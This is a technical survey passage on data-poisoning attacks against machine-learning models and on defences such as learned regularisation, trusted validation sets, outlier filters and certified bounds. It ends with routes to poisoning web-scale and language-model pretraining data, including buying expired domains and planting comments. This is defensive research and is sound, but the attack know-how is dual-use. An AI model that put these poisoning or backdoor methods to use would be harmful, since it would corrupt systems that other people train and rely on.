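$X_p$ holds the features of all the poisoning points, whose labels the attacker fixes in advance. $L$ is the loss on the poisoned training set and $V$ is the loss on the trusted set. In this section, the strength of the penalty is $e^{\lambda}$. The attacker knows the trusted examples and uses them to measure the damage, but cannot change them.

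The worst-case error depends on whether the defender or the attacker chooses first. Suppose a weak penalty leads to 20% error under attack A and 6% under attack B, while a strong penalty leads to 8% under A and 15% under B. A defender who chooses first should pick the strong penalty, and the error may then reach 15%. A defender who chooses after the poison has arrived can use the strong penalty against A and the weak one against B, which keeps the error to at most 8%. Defenders normally choose after the poison arrives, so the formula, which has the defender choose first, is the more cautious version. In practice the method looks for a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing its choice slightly.

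The defender's gradient follows from the same argument as the attacker's. Training ends where the gradient of the bracketed objective is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda}=-e^{\lambda}\,w^{*\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_w V ,$$

where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. Raising $\lambda$ moves the weights by $-e^{\lambda}H^{-1}w^*$ per unit, which shrinks them. If the loss on the trusted set falls as the weights shrink, the derivative is negative and the defender should raise $\lambda$. Poison that inflates the weights in harmful directions tends to create exactly this situation.

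The method estimates both gradients by back-gradient optimisation. For logistic regression on digits, each round works as follows:

1. Train the model from zero for 140 steps on the poisoned data.
2. Trace the steps backwards to find how the trusted loss depends on every poisoned pixel and on $\lambda$.
3. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the permitted range.
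4. Move $\lambda$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

After 140 rounds, the attacker fixes the batch and starts on the next. Each batch contains 350 images, so the attacker adjusts 274,400 pixel values at once. Grid search is impractical with that many values, but a defender who has only one penalty to set can still use it.

### One poisoned point in two dimensions

*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect with a small example that uses 16 points from each of two normal distributions, centred at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$. The attacker added one mislabelled point, 3% of the training set, and could place it anywhere between −9.5 and 9.5 on both axes.

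Without a regularisation penalty, the single malicious point moved the boundary of a logistic regression classifier substantially, and it did much more harm in some positions than in others. With a penalty of strength 20, the boundary hardly moved and the error was nearly the same for every position. For each position, the best of many penalties was then chosen by the error on 64 clean validation points. This penalty was much stronger for the positions where the point would have harmed the unregularised model most.

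The example favours strong regularisation. A very strong penalty produces an averaging classifier, which has the right direction here because the two classes have the same shape and their centres differ only horizontally. On other data, its direction may be wrong.

### Fixed and learned penalties under attack

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published the main experiments in 2023. The experiments use the digits 0 and 8 and two-class versions of Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training examples each. The trusted set has 500 examples for the digits and clothes and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker replaces up to 35% of the training set. The results are averages over ten random splits.

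The experiments compared four ways of setting the regularisation penalty and computed a new attack against each. One used a very strong L2 penalty of 1,000 for the digit and clothing datasets and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. For logistic regression, the results followed the same pattern on all three datasets.

| L2 penalty | Error without poison | Error under heavy poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
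| Tuned by cross-validation on clean data | Low | Rises sharply |
| Very strong, fixed | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Learned on the trusted set | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately |

At high contamination, the learned penalty did about as well as the very strong one. Its advantage over a fixed strong penalty is therefore greatest with little or no poison, when strong regularisation only reduces accuracy.

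The most important result for ordinary practice is that the penalty tuned on clean data fails. Cross-validation splits the training set into parts, trains on all but one of them, measures the error on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. On easy clean data, regularising does little to lower that error. In the 2021 experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried penalties from 0.0003 to 2.7 in this way and saw no benefit from going higher. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found the same in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Cross-validation on clean data selected a penalty so weak that they left regularisation out of the rest of the study.

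This helps to interpret the results of Demontis and colleagues, who tested only one weak and one strong regularisation setting for each learner. A developer who tunes for accuracy on clean data of this kind is likely to choose a setting closer to the weak one. This also supports the objection to Xiao and colleagues, whose search for the best penalty probably left their models with little protection.

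The learned penalty rose with the share of poisoned points and then levelled off. Without a penalty, poisoning made the weights grow, and the learned penalty largely prevented this. The plateau fits the theory that once regularisation is very strong, strengthening it further stops changing the classifier's predictions.

The strength of the regularisation matters here, as well as whether it adapts to the attack. The simpler logistic model of Demontis and colleagues had a penalty of 0.2 and reached 28% error at 20% contamination, which is hardly robust. They used the digits 8 and 9, which are more alike than the 0 and 8 of the 2023 experiments, and trained on a tenth as many images. The 2020 paper cites an earlier experiment by members of the same group in which a given share of poison did less harm when the training set was larger. The larger amount of clean data may therefore also partly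 explain the milder damage in the 2023 results.

### L1 against L2

In the 2023 experiments, L1 and L2 regularisation reduced the error under attack by about the same amount when their strength was tuned on the trusted set, even though stability theory favours L2. This may be because ordinary images are not close to the worst case for L1, in which features are perfectly duplicated.

The two penalties did differ in their effect on the list of important features, which stayed more stable under a very strong L2 penalty than under a very strong L1 penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured this stability with the same consistency index as Xiao and colleagues, for instance on the 20, 40 and 80 most heavily weighted pixels of the digits. Poison lowered the index in every case, and regularisation slowed the fall.

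With the learned penalty, the stability of the features generally fell between the levels seen with no penalty and with a very strong one. This is unsurprising, because the defender chose the penalty to lower the loss, not to preserve the features. A developer who wants to use the weights to explain the model, or to discard low-ranked features, would need a different criterion for choosing the penalty.

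The two studies suggest that the choice between L1 and L2 regularisation matters much less than the strength of the penalty. Xiao and colleagues found ridge only slightly more accurate than the Lasso under attack, at penalties that left both highly vulnerable.

### Neural networks

The same experiments included small neural networks with two hidden layers, which had about 25,000 weights for the digits and clothes and 199,000 for CIFAR-10. Regularisation reduced the damage more for these networks than for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the networks' greater capacity, which gives an attacker more ways to change the decision boundary.

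Demontis and colleagues tested neural networks only against poisoning points computed on other kinds of model. In the experiments here, the attacker computed the points on the network itself, and the error of unregularised networks rose significantly on all three datasets. This makes it more likely that the earlier networks resisted poisoning on digits because the points were poorly matched to them, although the two studies used different networks and digit pairs.

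In their 2020 paper, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a network on 512 images of dogs and fish, described by 2,048 features from a larger network, with 171 trusted images. With a penalty close to zero, replacing 16.6% of the training set with poison raised the error to 12%. With a learned penalty, the error rose moderately until about 10% contamination and then stopped rising. With a strong fixed penalty, it barely changed. Without poison, the learned penalty gave the lowest error of the three.

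The defender can also learn a separate penalty for each layer of a network. In the 2023 experiments, this gave nearly the same error as a single penalty. At low contamination, the penalties on the later layers rose fastest. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalty on the first layer began to catch up at around 20% contamination. The paper concludes that moderate attacks act mainly on the later layers and heavy ones on the whole network.

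For neural networks, the learned penalty was compared only with no penalty and a very strong one, because cross-validation on clean data required too much computation. Most developers would choose the penalty by cross-validation, so the benefit over an ordinarily tuned network could be smaller.

### How much trusted data the defender needs

With a learned penalty, a larger trusted set raised test error on the digits and clothes but lowered it on CIFAR-10. A larger set can increase the damage because the attacker uses the same examples. When there are few of them, the poison harms the model on those particular examples but does less harm on new ones. Consistent with this, the attack without regularisation did more damage on the digits and CIFAR-10 when the trusted set was larger.

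The advantage of a small trusted set depends on the attacker measuring the damage on the defender's own examples. An attacker who collected a few thousand clean images from the same source could use those instead, and the advantage would disappear. This result is therefore not a reason to keep the trusted set small.

A small set also makes the defender's choice less reliable. If the true error is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is about one percentage point with 500 examples and about three with 50. With 50 examples, a defender could easily mistake a poor penalty for a good one. These experiments choose the penalty by loss, which draws more information from each example than counting errors does, but the loss estimate also becomes noisier as the set shrinks.

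### When the validation data are poisoned too

Many developers have no trusted data set and tune by cross-validation on the data they have. If those data contain poison, every part of the split contains some, and a model scores better when it predicts the false labels. An error on a poisoned example therefore means disagreeing with its false label. Suppose 20% of the examples are poisoned and two penalties have the following error rates on held-out parts.

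| Penalty | Error on clean examples | Error on poisoned examples | Error that cross-validation reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Strong | 6% | 90% | 23% |

With cross-validation, the learner would pick the weak penalty, which leads to more than twice as many mistakes on clean data as the strong penalty it would pick with a trusted set. These figures are invented, and it is unknown how often real attacks cause such a reversal, because the experiments used cross-validation only on clean data. However, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues state that a learner in this position loses the protection of the trusted set.

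The 2021 paper advises organisations to readjust the penalty regularly as threats change, which requires an up-to-date trusted set. If the inputs drift, old trusted examples stop representing them, and collecting new ones gives an attacker another chance to poison the set.

### Whether a stronger attack would succeed

The attacker's problem becomes harder once the defender can respond. It is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve it in general, and the gradient search finds at best a local solution. Some of the learned penalty's success could therefore be due to a weaker attack.

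This is plausible because the attacker freezes each batch of poison before computing the next, whereas a better attacker would revise the early batches. At 35% contamination the learned penalty is strong, but the attacker computed four of the five batches when the training set held less poison and the penalty was often weaker.

The modest damage in the dog and fish experiment supports the same conclusion. Even with almost no regularisation, the network's error was 12%, which is lower than the share of poisoned points. Suya and colleagues raised a linear SVM's error to about 9% on similar pictures with only 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. Either the network was considerably more robust than the SVM, or the search found an attack much weaker than the worst possible one.

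However, the main conclusion does not depend entirely on this search. For any poison, a defender can train the model with several penalties, including a very strong one, and keep the version with the lowest loss on the trusted set. That version's loss on the trusted set is never higher than the loss with the very strong penalty. So if a strong fixed penalty limits the damage, choosing the penalty after the attack limits it at least as well, apart from any difference between the model's loss on the trusted examples and its loss on new data.

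The evidence that a strong fixed penalty resists poisoning also comes from gradient attacks. On digits, the surrogate attacks of Demontis and colleagues did little or no extra harm to their strongly regularised logistic model, but a great deal to the linear SVM. Running such attacks on the models with learned penalties would be a useful check.

### Other uses for the trusted data

Choosing a penalty uses very little of the information in 500 clean examples. The simplest alternative is to train on those examples alone, so that poison in the other data has no effect. In the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, linear models trained on 500 clean digits misclassified only 3–5% of new ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do not include this option in their comparison. Under heavy poisoning, it could be hard to beat for distinguishing 0 from 8, and the 5,000 untrusted images are worth using only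 if they bring the error below that of a model trained on the clean examples alone.

Harder tasks need more data than a trusted set can supply. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, use the trusted examples to find wrong labels in the rest of the training data. Their method looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the retrained model classify the trusted examples correctly, and passes the examples whose labels it would change to a human expert. This targets the faulty examples, whereas a regularisation penalty weakens the influence of good and bad examples alike.

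The 2026 regression study tested this approach against poison designed to look inconspicuous. It did well on three of four datasets but poorly on Boston Housing, a set of house prices. Either of two things could explain the poor result. The defender had only 8 trusted examples for 253 training points, compared with 48 to 296 trusted examples on the other datasets. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also set the method to reject 40% of the training points, which is a serious loss when there are so few.

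Trusted examples can also help to recognise backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that, at 5% contamination, a detector given 50 trusted CIFAR-10 images ranked a random backdoored example as more suspicious than a random clean one 98.8% of the time. Using more than 250 trusted images improved detection little further. Indiscriminate poison has no common trigger, so the same number of trusted examples may be less effective against it.

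Another option, mentioned in the 2023 paper, is to learn a separate weight for every training example, so that harmful ones count for less. With 5,000 weights and only 500 trusted examples to tune them on, the learner could easily overfit the trusted set. A single regularisation penalty avoids most of that risk, and developers can tune it with tools already in use. It is a sensible first step for anyone with a few hundred clean examples, but nobody has yet shown that it is the best use of them.

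## Guarantees computed for a given dataset, and the effect of filtering

Experiments with attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage, whereas a certificate is a computed upper bound that holds for every attack of a stated kind. The certificate depends on assumptions about where the poisoned points can lie or what the attacker can change.

### Confining the poison to a region

Steinhardt and colleagues computed such limits for SVMs trained on data from which outliers had been removed. They used the two filters that Suya and colleagues later combined. The sphere filter measures a point's distance from the centre of its class, and the slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The points that pass both filters form a region $F$, and the attacker may add $\varepsilon n$ points anywhere inside it.

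The limit rests on the same argument as the ceiling that Suya and colleagues computed: the poisoned model's clean loss can't exceed the total loss of any other model $w$ on the clean and poisoned data together. If $L(w)$ is the average hinge loss on the clean data, then

$$U(w)=L(w)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(w;x,y)$$

is a limit for every attack inside the region. It depends on the attack only through the single worst permitted point, which an optimiser can find quickly for a linear model.

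This limits the loss on clean training data. For the limit to extend to new data, the loss there must be similar, which Steinhardt and colleagues justify with regularisation. If the weights have a length of at most $\rho$, the two losses differ by at most roughly $\rho$ times the length of the longest input, divided by $\sqrt n$. With 13,007 images of length up to 28 and $\rho=1$, that is about 0.25, which is larger than the limits they obtained on the loss for digits. The formula is pessimistic, but it means that the certificates are approximate.

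The calculation also assumes that the filter doesn't discard important clean examples. In the plotted cases, each threshold is at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter removes about 30% of the genuine examples. Thousands of similar digits remain, but a small or varied dataset could lose important examples.

### The attack that comes with the limit

The search for the lowest limit also produces an attack, the original version of the min-max attack. It starts with all weights at zero and runs for $T=\varepsilon n$ rounds. In each round it finds the permitted point $(x_t,y_t)$ with the highest loss under the current model $w_t$, adds this point to the attack, and moves the model slightly to reduce the combined loss on the clean data and the new point. It also records the lowest value of $U$ so far, $U^*$. Since each point is the worst one for the model of its round,

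$$U^*\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(w_t)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L(w_t)+\varepsilon\,\ell(w_t;x_t,y_t)\big].$$

The update rule comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that must adapt to data as they arrive. It guarantees that the average on the right is only slightly higher than the best that any single fixed model could have achieved on the same points. The difference is the average regret. The best fixed model is simply the SVM trained on the clean data plus all $T$ attack points. If $A$ is that model's total loss divided by $n$, and $M$ is the same quantity under the best possible attack, then

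$$A\le M\le U^*\le A+\text{average regret}.$$

The average regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so on a large dataset the total loss caused by the attack is close to the limit. No other attack in the region can then cause a noticeably higher total loss.

They match on the total loss, which includes the loss on the poisoned points, so an attack could reach the limit and still do little harm to clean examples. This hardly happened on the image data. Except when there were few poisoned points, the SVM fitted them almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining loss came from clean examples.

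### Images and text

For their main results, Steinhardt and colleagues assumed that the filter uses the true class centres, so the attacker can't influence the filter. The text datasets were Enron and IMDB. IMDB consists of film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Poisoned per 100 clean | Clean error | Highest error under attack | Limit for every attack |
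|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30 | 1% | up to 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30 | 1% | up to 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3 | 12% | 23% | well above the attack |

Much of the guarantee on digits depends on the filter. Without one, Suya and colleagues could only guarantee an error of at most 20.1% on the same two digits, even though the share of poisoned points was a tenth as large.

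The same filter offered little protection on IMDB. Most of the dataset's 89,527 words have nothing to do with whether a review is favourable, so they make genuine reviews differ from one another without moving the two classes further apart. The filter has to accept reviews that differ this much, which leaves the attacker a large region in which to place malicious points.

On both text datasets, a wide gap remained between the limit and what the attack achieved. The limit is probably too high because it ignores the requirement that word counts be whole numbers. The attack meets this requirement but relies on approximate solutions, so it may be weaker than the best possible attack. The 23% error is firm evidence that IMDB is vulnerable, but little can be concluded from the limit about how much worse the error could get.

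### When the poison helps to build the filter

A real defender rarely knows the true class centres and would usually estimate them from the training data, including the poisoned points. Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that uses these estimated centres on the two image datasets. With 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, the error on 1s and 7s reached 40%, compared with an upper limit of 7% when the filter uses the true centres. On Dogfish the error reached 22%.

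Adding more poison shifts a class's estimated centre further, so a sphere filter around that centre accepts poison farther from the true one. Suppose the classes are equally large and the attacker puts all the poison in one place with one label. If the ratio of poisoned to genuine points is 30%, that class has 30 poisoned points for every 50 genuine ones, and its estimated centre moves 37.5% of the way towards the poison. A filter with a fixed radius then accepts poison 1.6 times as far from the true centre as it would without the shift. At a ratio of 3%, the centre moves less than 6% of the way, and the filter accepts poison only 1.06 times as far out.

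The slab filter failed worse, because moving a class centre also rotates the line along which the filter measures distance. In the attack on digits, nearly all the poison was at one location far beyond the centre of the opposite class. The true slab would have excluded that location, but the rotated slab included it.

At poisoning ratios up to 5%, the computed limit on the training loss for 1s and 7s was still only 0.12, which would keep the error below about 12%. This limit is less certain than the one for a fixed filter. The region of points the filter accepts now depends on the whole attack, and a mixture of two attacks that pass the filter may not pass it, so the loss from the attack is no longer guaranteed to match the limit. The calculation also tries random divisions of the poison among at most four locations, so it could miss the worst one.

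A defender with a few hundred trusted examples could estimate the class centres from those alone, so that the attacker could not influence the filter. Computing the certificate requires the clean training data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee the performance of a system in use.

### Attackers who plan for the filter

Koh and colleagues tested a wider range of filters, each set to remove the most unusual 5% of every class. Besides the sphere and slab filters, they used three that respond more closely to the details of the data:

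- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points that it fits worst.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away.

The attacker added 3 points for every 100 clean ones and had to succeed against each filter separately. The error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The filters could discard more points than the attacker had added, but they mostly discarded clean ones.

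Two weaknesses explain this. Filters that compare points with their surroundings can miss poisoned points that sit close together, because each one has poisoned neighbours and looks ordinary. A tight group also pushes the model to fit it more closely, which lowers the loss on those points, and it can pull the SVD filter's main directions towards itself. In principle, concentrating the poison need not weaken the attack. For two-class SVMs and logistic regression with a convex region for each class, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points, one per class, can reproduce the effect of any attack with no more poison.

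The sphere and slab filters resist concentrated attacks, since adding 3% poisoned points barely moves a class centre. But they accept points from a large region, and an attacker who optimises within it can still do great damage to text classifiers. All five filters are automatic. A person reading the poisoned emails might notice that they are ungrammatical, but few organisations can read everything they train on.

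### Why more regularisation can weaken a filter

Koh and colleagues also varied the penalty. A stronger penalty usually raised the error that the attack caused despite the sphere filter, although it could make the loss filter more effective. The increase in error seems to contradict the experiments in which simple models withstood poison better than complex ones.

For example, suppose 100 clean signed inputs are all 0.1 along one direction and 0 along another. Suppose also that genuine examples vary widely in many features unrelated to the label, so the sphere filter accepts points up to 4 units from the class centre. The attacker adds three signed points at $(-3.5,\,1.5)$, which is 3.9 units from the centre. The results for an SVM without a constant term are as follows.

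| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weights | Score of a clean example | Score of a poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1.27, 3.62) | 0.13 (correct) | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | (−0.05, 0.44) | −0.005 (wrong) | 0.8 |

The weakly regularised model fits the poison by putting a large weight on the second direction, which does no harm because clean examples are zero in that direction. The stronger penalty prevents such a large weight, so the model has to fit the poison partly through the first direction, and this reverses all its predictions on clean data. The change happens at a penalty of about 0.06. Steinhardt and colleagues likewise suggest that, on their digits and Dogfish datasets, the SVM could fit poison that passed the filter while still fitting the rest of the data.

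The loss filter is different because it misses poisoned points only when the filter's own model fits them. If a stronger penalty prevents the model from fitting them, their loss stays high and they become easier to find.

Regularisation helps when the poison lies along a direction in which new inputs vary but the clean training data barely do, as in the small digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues. Those experiments also used no filter. A filter removes the most extreme points, whose influence a penalty would otherwise limit, so adding a penalty after filtering may help less and have the same drawbacks. The amount of clean data is probably not the whole explanation, because IMDB also has more features than training examples.

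The certificate for a fixed filter involves a similar trade-off. It is the lowest $U(w)$ among all models whose weight vector has norm at most $\rho$. A smaller $\rho$ allows fewer models, so the bound on the training loss stays the same or rises, while the gap between training and test loss shrinks. A defender who uses a filter therefore can't assume that a stronger penalty is safer, but can compare several penalties on trusted examples. In the case above, even a few clean examples would be enough to show that 0.01 works and 0.1 does not.

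### Flipped labels and linear classifiers

Certificates against label flips need no filter, because the attacker cannot change the inputs. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who wants one test input to receive a chosen label. They define robustness $r$ as the smallest number of training labels that must change for some linear classifier to agree with all the training labels and give the test input the chosen label. Equivalently, $r$ is the smallest number of original training labels that a linear classifier can contradict while giving the test input the chosen label.

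They prove that deciding whether $r$ is below a given number is NP-complete, so they calculate upper and lower bounds instead. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count the original labels it contradicts. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, solve each part exactly, and add the results. Any classifier that achieves $r$ on the full data must contradict at least the minimum number of labels in each part, so the sum can't exceed $r$.

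The table gives averages over all test inputs for five of the 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's answer after being retrained with the labels behind the upper bound changed.

| Dataset | Training labels | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-written digits 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 (3%) | 33% |
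| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 (13%) | 98% |
| Film reviews (SST), word features | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 (25%) | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 (32%) | 93% |

For one handwritten 0, changing two training labels was enough to make 4 a possible answer. Most of the lower bounds are too low to give much assurance. Splitting Fashion-MNIST into 20 or more parts leaves at most 540 images in each, fewer than the 784 features. A linear classifier can fit almost any labels on so few images, so the minimum number of label changes for each part is close to zero.

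Because of how $r$ is defined, the lower bound is also not a guarantee for a particular trained model. If no linear classifier fits the clean data well, $r$ is large even without an attacker, because it counts every label that a straight boundary gets wrong. A trained SVM can make some training errors, and its prediction may change after far fewer label changes. On the film reviews, an earlier method that uses knowledge of the learner changed only 67 labels on average, and the attack then succeeded 61% of the time. The definition leaves out regularisation, so these results can't show whether it helps.

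### Exact certificates for kernel SVMs

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, include the learner in the calculation and find the exact worst case for an SVM with any kernel and no constant term. Their method uses the conditions that hold at the end of SVM training as constraints and adds a yes-or-no variable for each label to record whether the attacker flips it. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers can solve exactly if it is small enough. If the lowest score the attacker can force on a test input is still on the correct side of the decision boundary, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction.

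The same guarantee covers certain neural networks. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the hinge loss makes the same predictions as an SVM with the neural tangent kernel. For wide but finite networks, the guarantee holds approximately, with high probability.

Sabanayagam and colleagues applied the method mainly to networks that classify items connected in a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. They also certified all test predictions together, which corresponds to indiscriminate poisoning because the attacker must use one set of flipped labels against all of them. For a two-class version of the citation dataset Cora-ML, the table shows the share of predictions that no permitted set of flips could change.

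| Labels flipped | Graph network (GCN) | Same network without its nonlinear step (SGC) | Network that ignores the graph (MLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 89% | 66% |
| 10% | 56% | 63% | 44% |
| 15% | 47% | 50% | 40% |

The training set had only ten labelled papers per class, so 5% means one flipped label and 15% means three. The calculation has three yes-or-no variables per label and becomes too slow beyond a few hundred labels.

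Between 15% and about 30%, the certified share hardly fell. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus on all their datasets, though not for every network, and do not know the cause. A very strongly regularised SVM, in which every label has equal weight, can produce one. Suppose each class has ten labels, and the similarity is 0.6 within a class and 0.4 between classes. An input from the positive class then scores $10\times0.6-10\times0.4=2$, and each positive label that the attacker flips lowers this by 1.2, so two flips misclassify the whole positive class. But those flips push the negative class further towards its correct answer, and no set of up to nine flips can reverse both classes at once. The certified share therefore drops to 50% at two flips and stays there up to nine. Certifying each input separately would not show this plateau, because the attacker could choose different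 flips for each input, and two would be enough to change any prediction.

The comparison between networks gives some support for using simpler models. Removing the nonlinear step maintained or improved certified robustness, and adding depth to networks with skip connections (links that bypass layers) made little difference or reduced it. However, these comparisons vary the architecture, and the main experiments chose $C$ by cross-validation instead of varying it.

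### Larger datasets and the effect of the penalty

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* extends exact certificates to datasets the size of MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also improves the guarantees for groups of models that train on separate parts of the data and vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for a class that also wins ties, so an attacker must switch four votes to change the result. The older guarantee assumes that one flipped label can switch any model, so it certifies only three flips. If switching each model takes at least 20 flips in its own part of the data, the attacker needs at least 80 flips, and the result is certified against 79.

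The improved calculation can let a defender use fewer parts. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with the improved calculation certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than 1,000 parts with the older one. The gain depends on the individual models being robust, so regularisation matters here, as it did in the earlier comparison of two penalties on MNIST.

The reason is clear in kernel regression, where the score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on the inputs and the penalty but not on the labels, so the attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most. With a weak penalty, one very similar training image might contribute 0.9 and ten others 0.05 each, for a score of 1.4. Flipping the largest contribution alone lowers the score to −0.4. With a strong penalty, 20 images might contribute 0.05 each for the same input, and the attacker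 would need 11 flips to make the score negative.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same link between wide networks and SVMs to derive certificates against attackers who alter features instead of labels. It reports that changing $C$ has little effect on accuracy but can strongly affect certified robustness. This agrees with the experiments in which a penalty tuned on clean data gave little protection.

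## Contamination rates in real systems and large models

Most of the experiments on digits, faces and spam contaminated between 1% and 35% of the training data. An attacker could plausibly reach such shares in a small system that learns from whatever people send it. In datasets collected from the web, researchers have mostly measured shares well below 1%. That is still enough to plant a hidden rule in a model or change its answer on one input. For some of these attacks, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

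### Spam filters

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They trained it on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added messages full of ordinary words and labelled as spam. With 101 such messages, 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it.

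Counting poisoned messages understates how much of the training text is poisoned. When 2% of the messages were poisoned, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail, so poison made up about 86% of the text.

SpamBayes also scores each word separately. Before smoothing, the score is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A score near 1 suggests spam. The table applies this formula to three invented words, with 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones.

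| Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Score before | Score after 101 poisoned emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,500 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The poison barely affects the common word. But it makes up 63% of the emails that contain the second word and 95% of those that contain the third, so poison that is 1% of the data overall can be a very large share of the examples that determine a particular prediction.

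Nelson and colleagues assumed that attackers could get emails into the training set and simulated the result. The assumption is reasonable for a filter that retrains on everything it receives. An attacker would have to send 2,500 emails to reach 20% contamination in a training set with 10,000 genuine ones, and sending that many is feasible but conspicuous.

### Datasets collected from the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of several popular datasets an outsider could alter. Many image datasets contain only web addresses with labels or captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. The last column gives the minimum share of each dataset that someone could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains.

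| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 60,000 | 6.5% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 100,000 | 4.5% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.7% | 0.17% |
| COYO-700M (captioned images) | 747 million | 1.5% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M (captioned images) | 408 million | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| LAION-2B-en (captioned images) | 2.3 billion | 0.3% | 0.01% |

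Someone who buys an expired domain can change the pictures it hosts but not their labels, so swapping in a different face has much the same effect as flipping a label. Even for FaceScrub, $1,000 buys enough domains to reach only about an eighth of the 5% contamination at which Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex face classifiers. An attacker with more money could get closer to that level on the oldest datasets, though not every expired domain is for sale.

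Wikipedia is more exposed because dataset builders use periodic copies of it, which can preserve malicious edits that editors later revert. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles and 1% to 25% of articles in other languages. They expect blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep real attacks well below these estimates.

The effect on a model depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. More than 75% of the training words for the language model BERT came from Wikipedia, so an attack that poisoned 6.5% of articles would reach about 5% of its training text. In Dolma 3, a more recent training dataset, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, and the same attack would reach about 0.004% of them.

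These figures show what attackers could have done. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and served no images from them, but counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images, and found no sign of a malicious purchase. The search covered only one method of attack and data up to 2022, so it is weak evidence about other methods or later years.

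After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets published digital fingerprints of the original images, which let users discard any that have changed. This protection discards a lot of data, because even resizing or re-encoding an image breaks the match. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints.

Attackers can also poison training data by posting comments on public web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in a language model's training data. Of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% had comment sections. In simulations, 72% of inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the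 three figures gives a chance of about 0.13%.

That figure is a share of pages. The share of poisoned text would be smaller, because the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, and they note that archived pages may not show defences against automated posting, which would make their estimate too high. They calculate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages.

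### Why 250 documents

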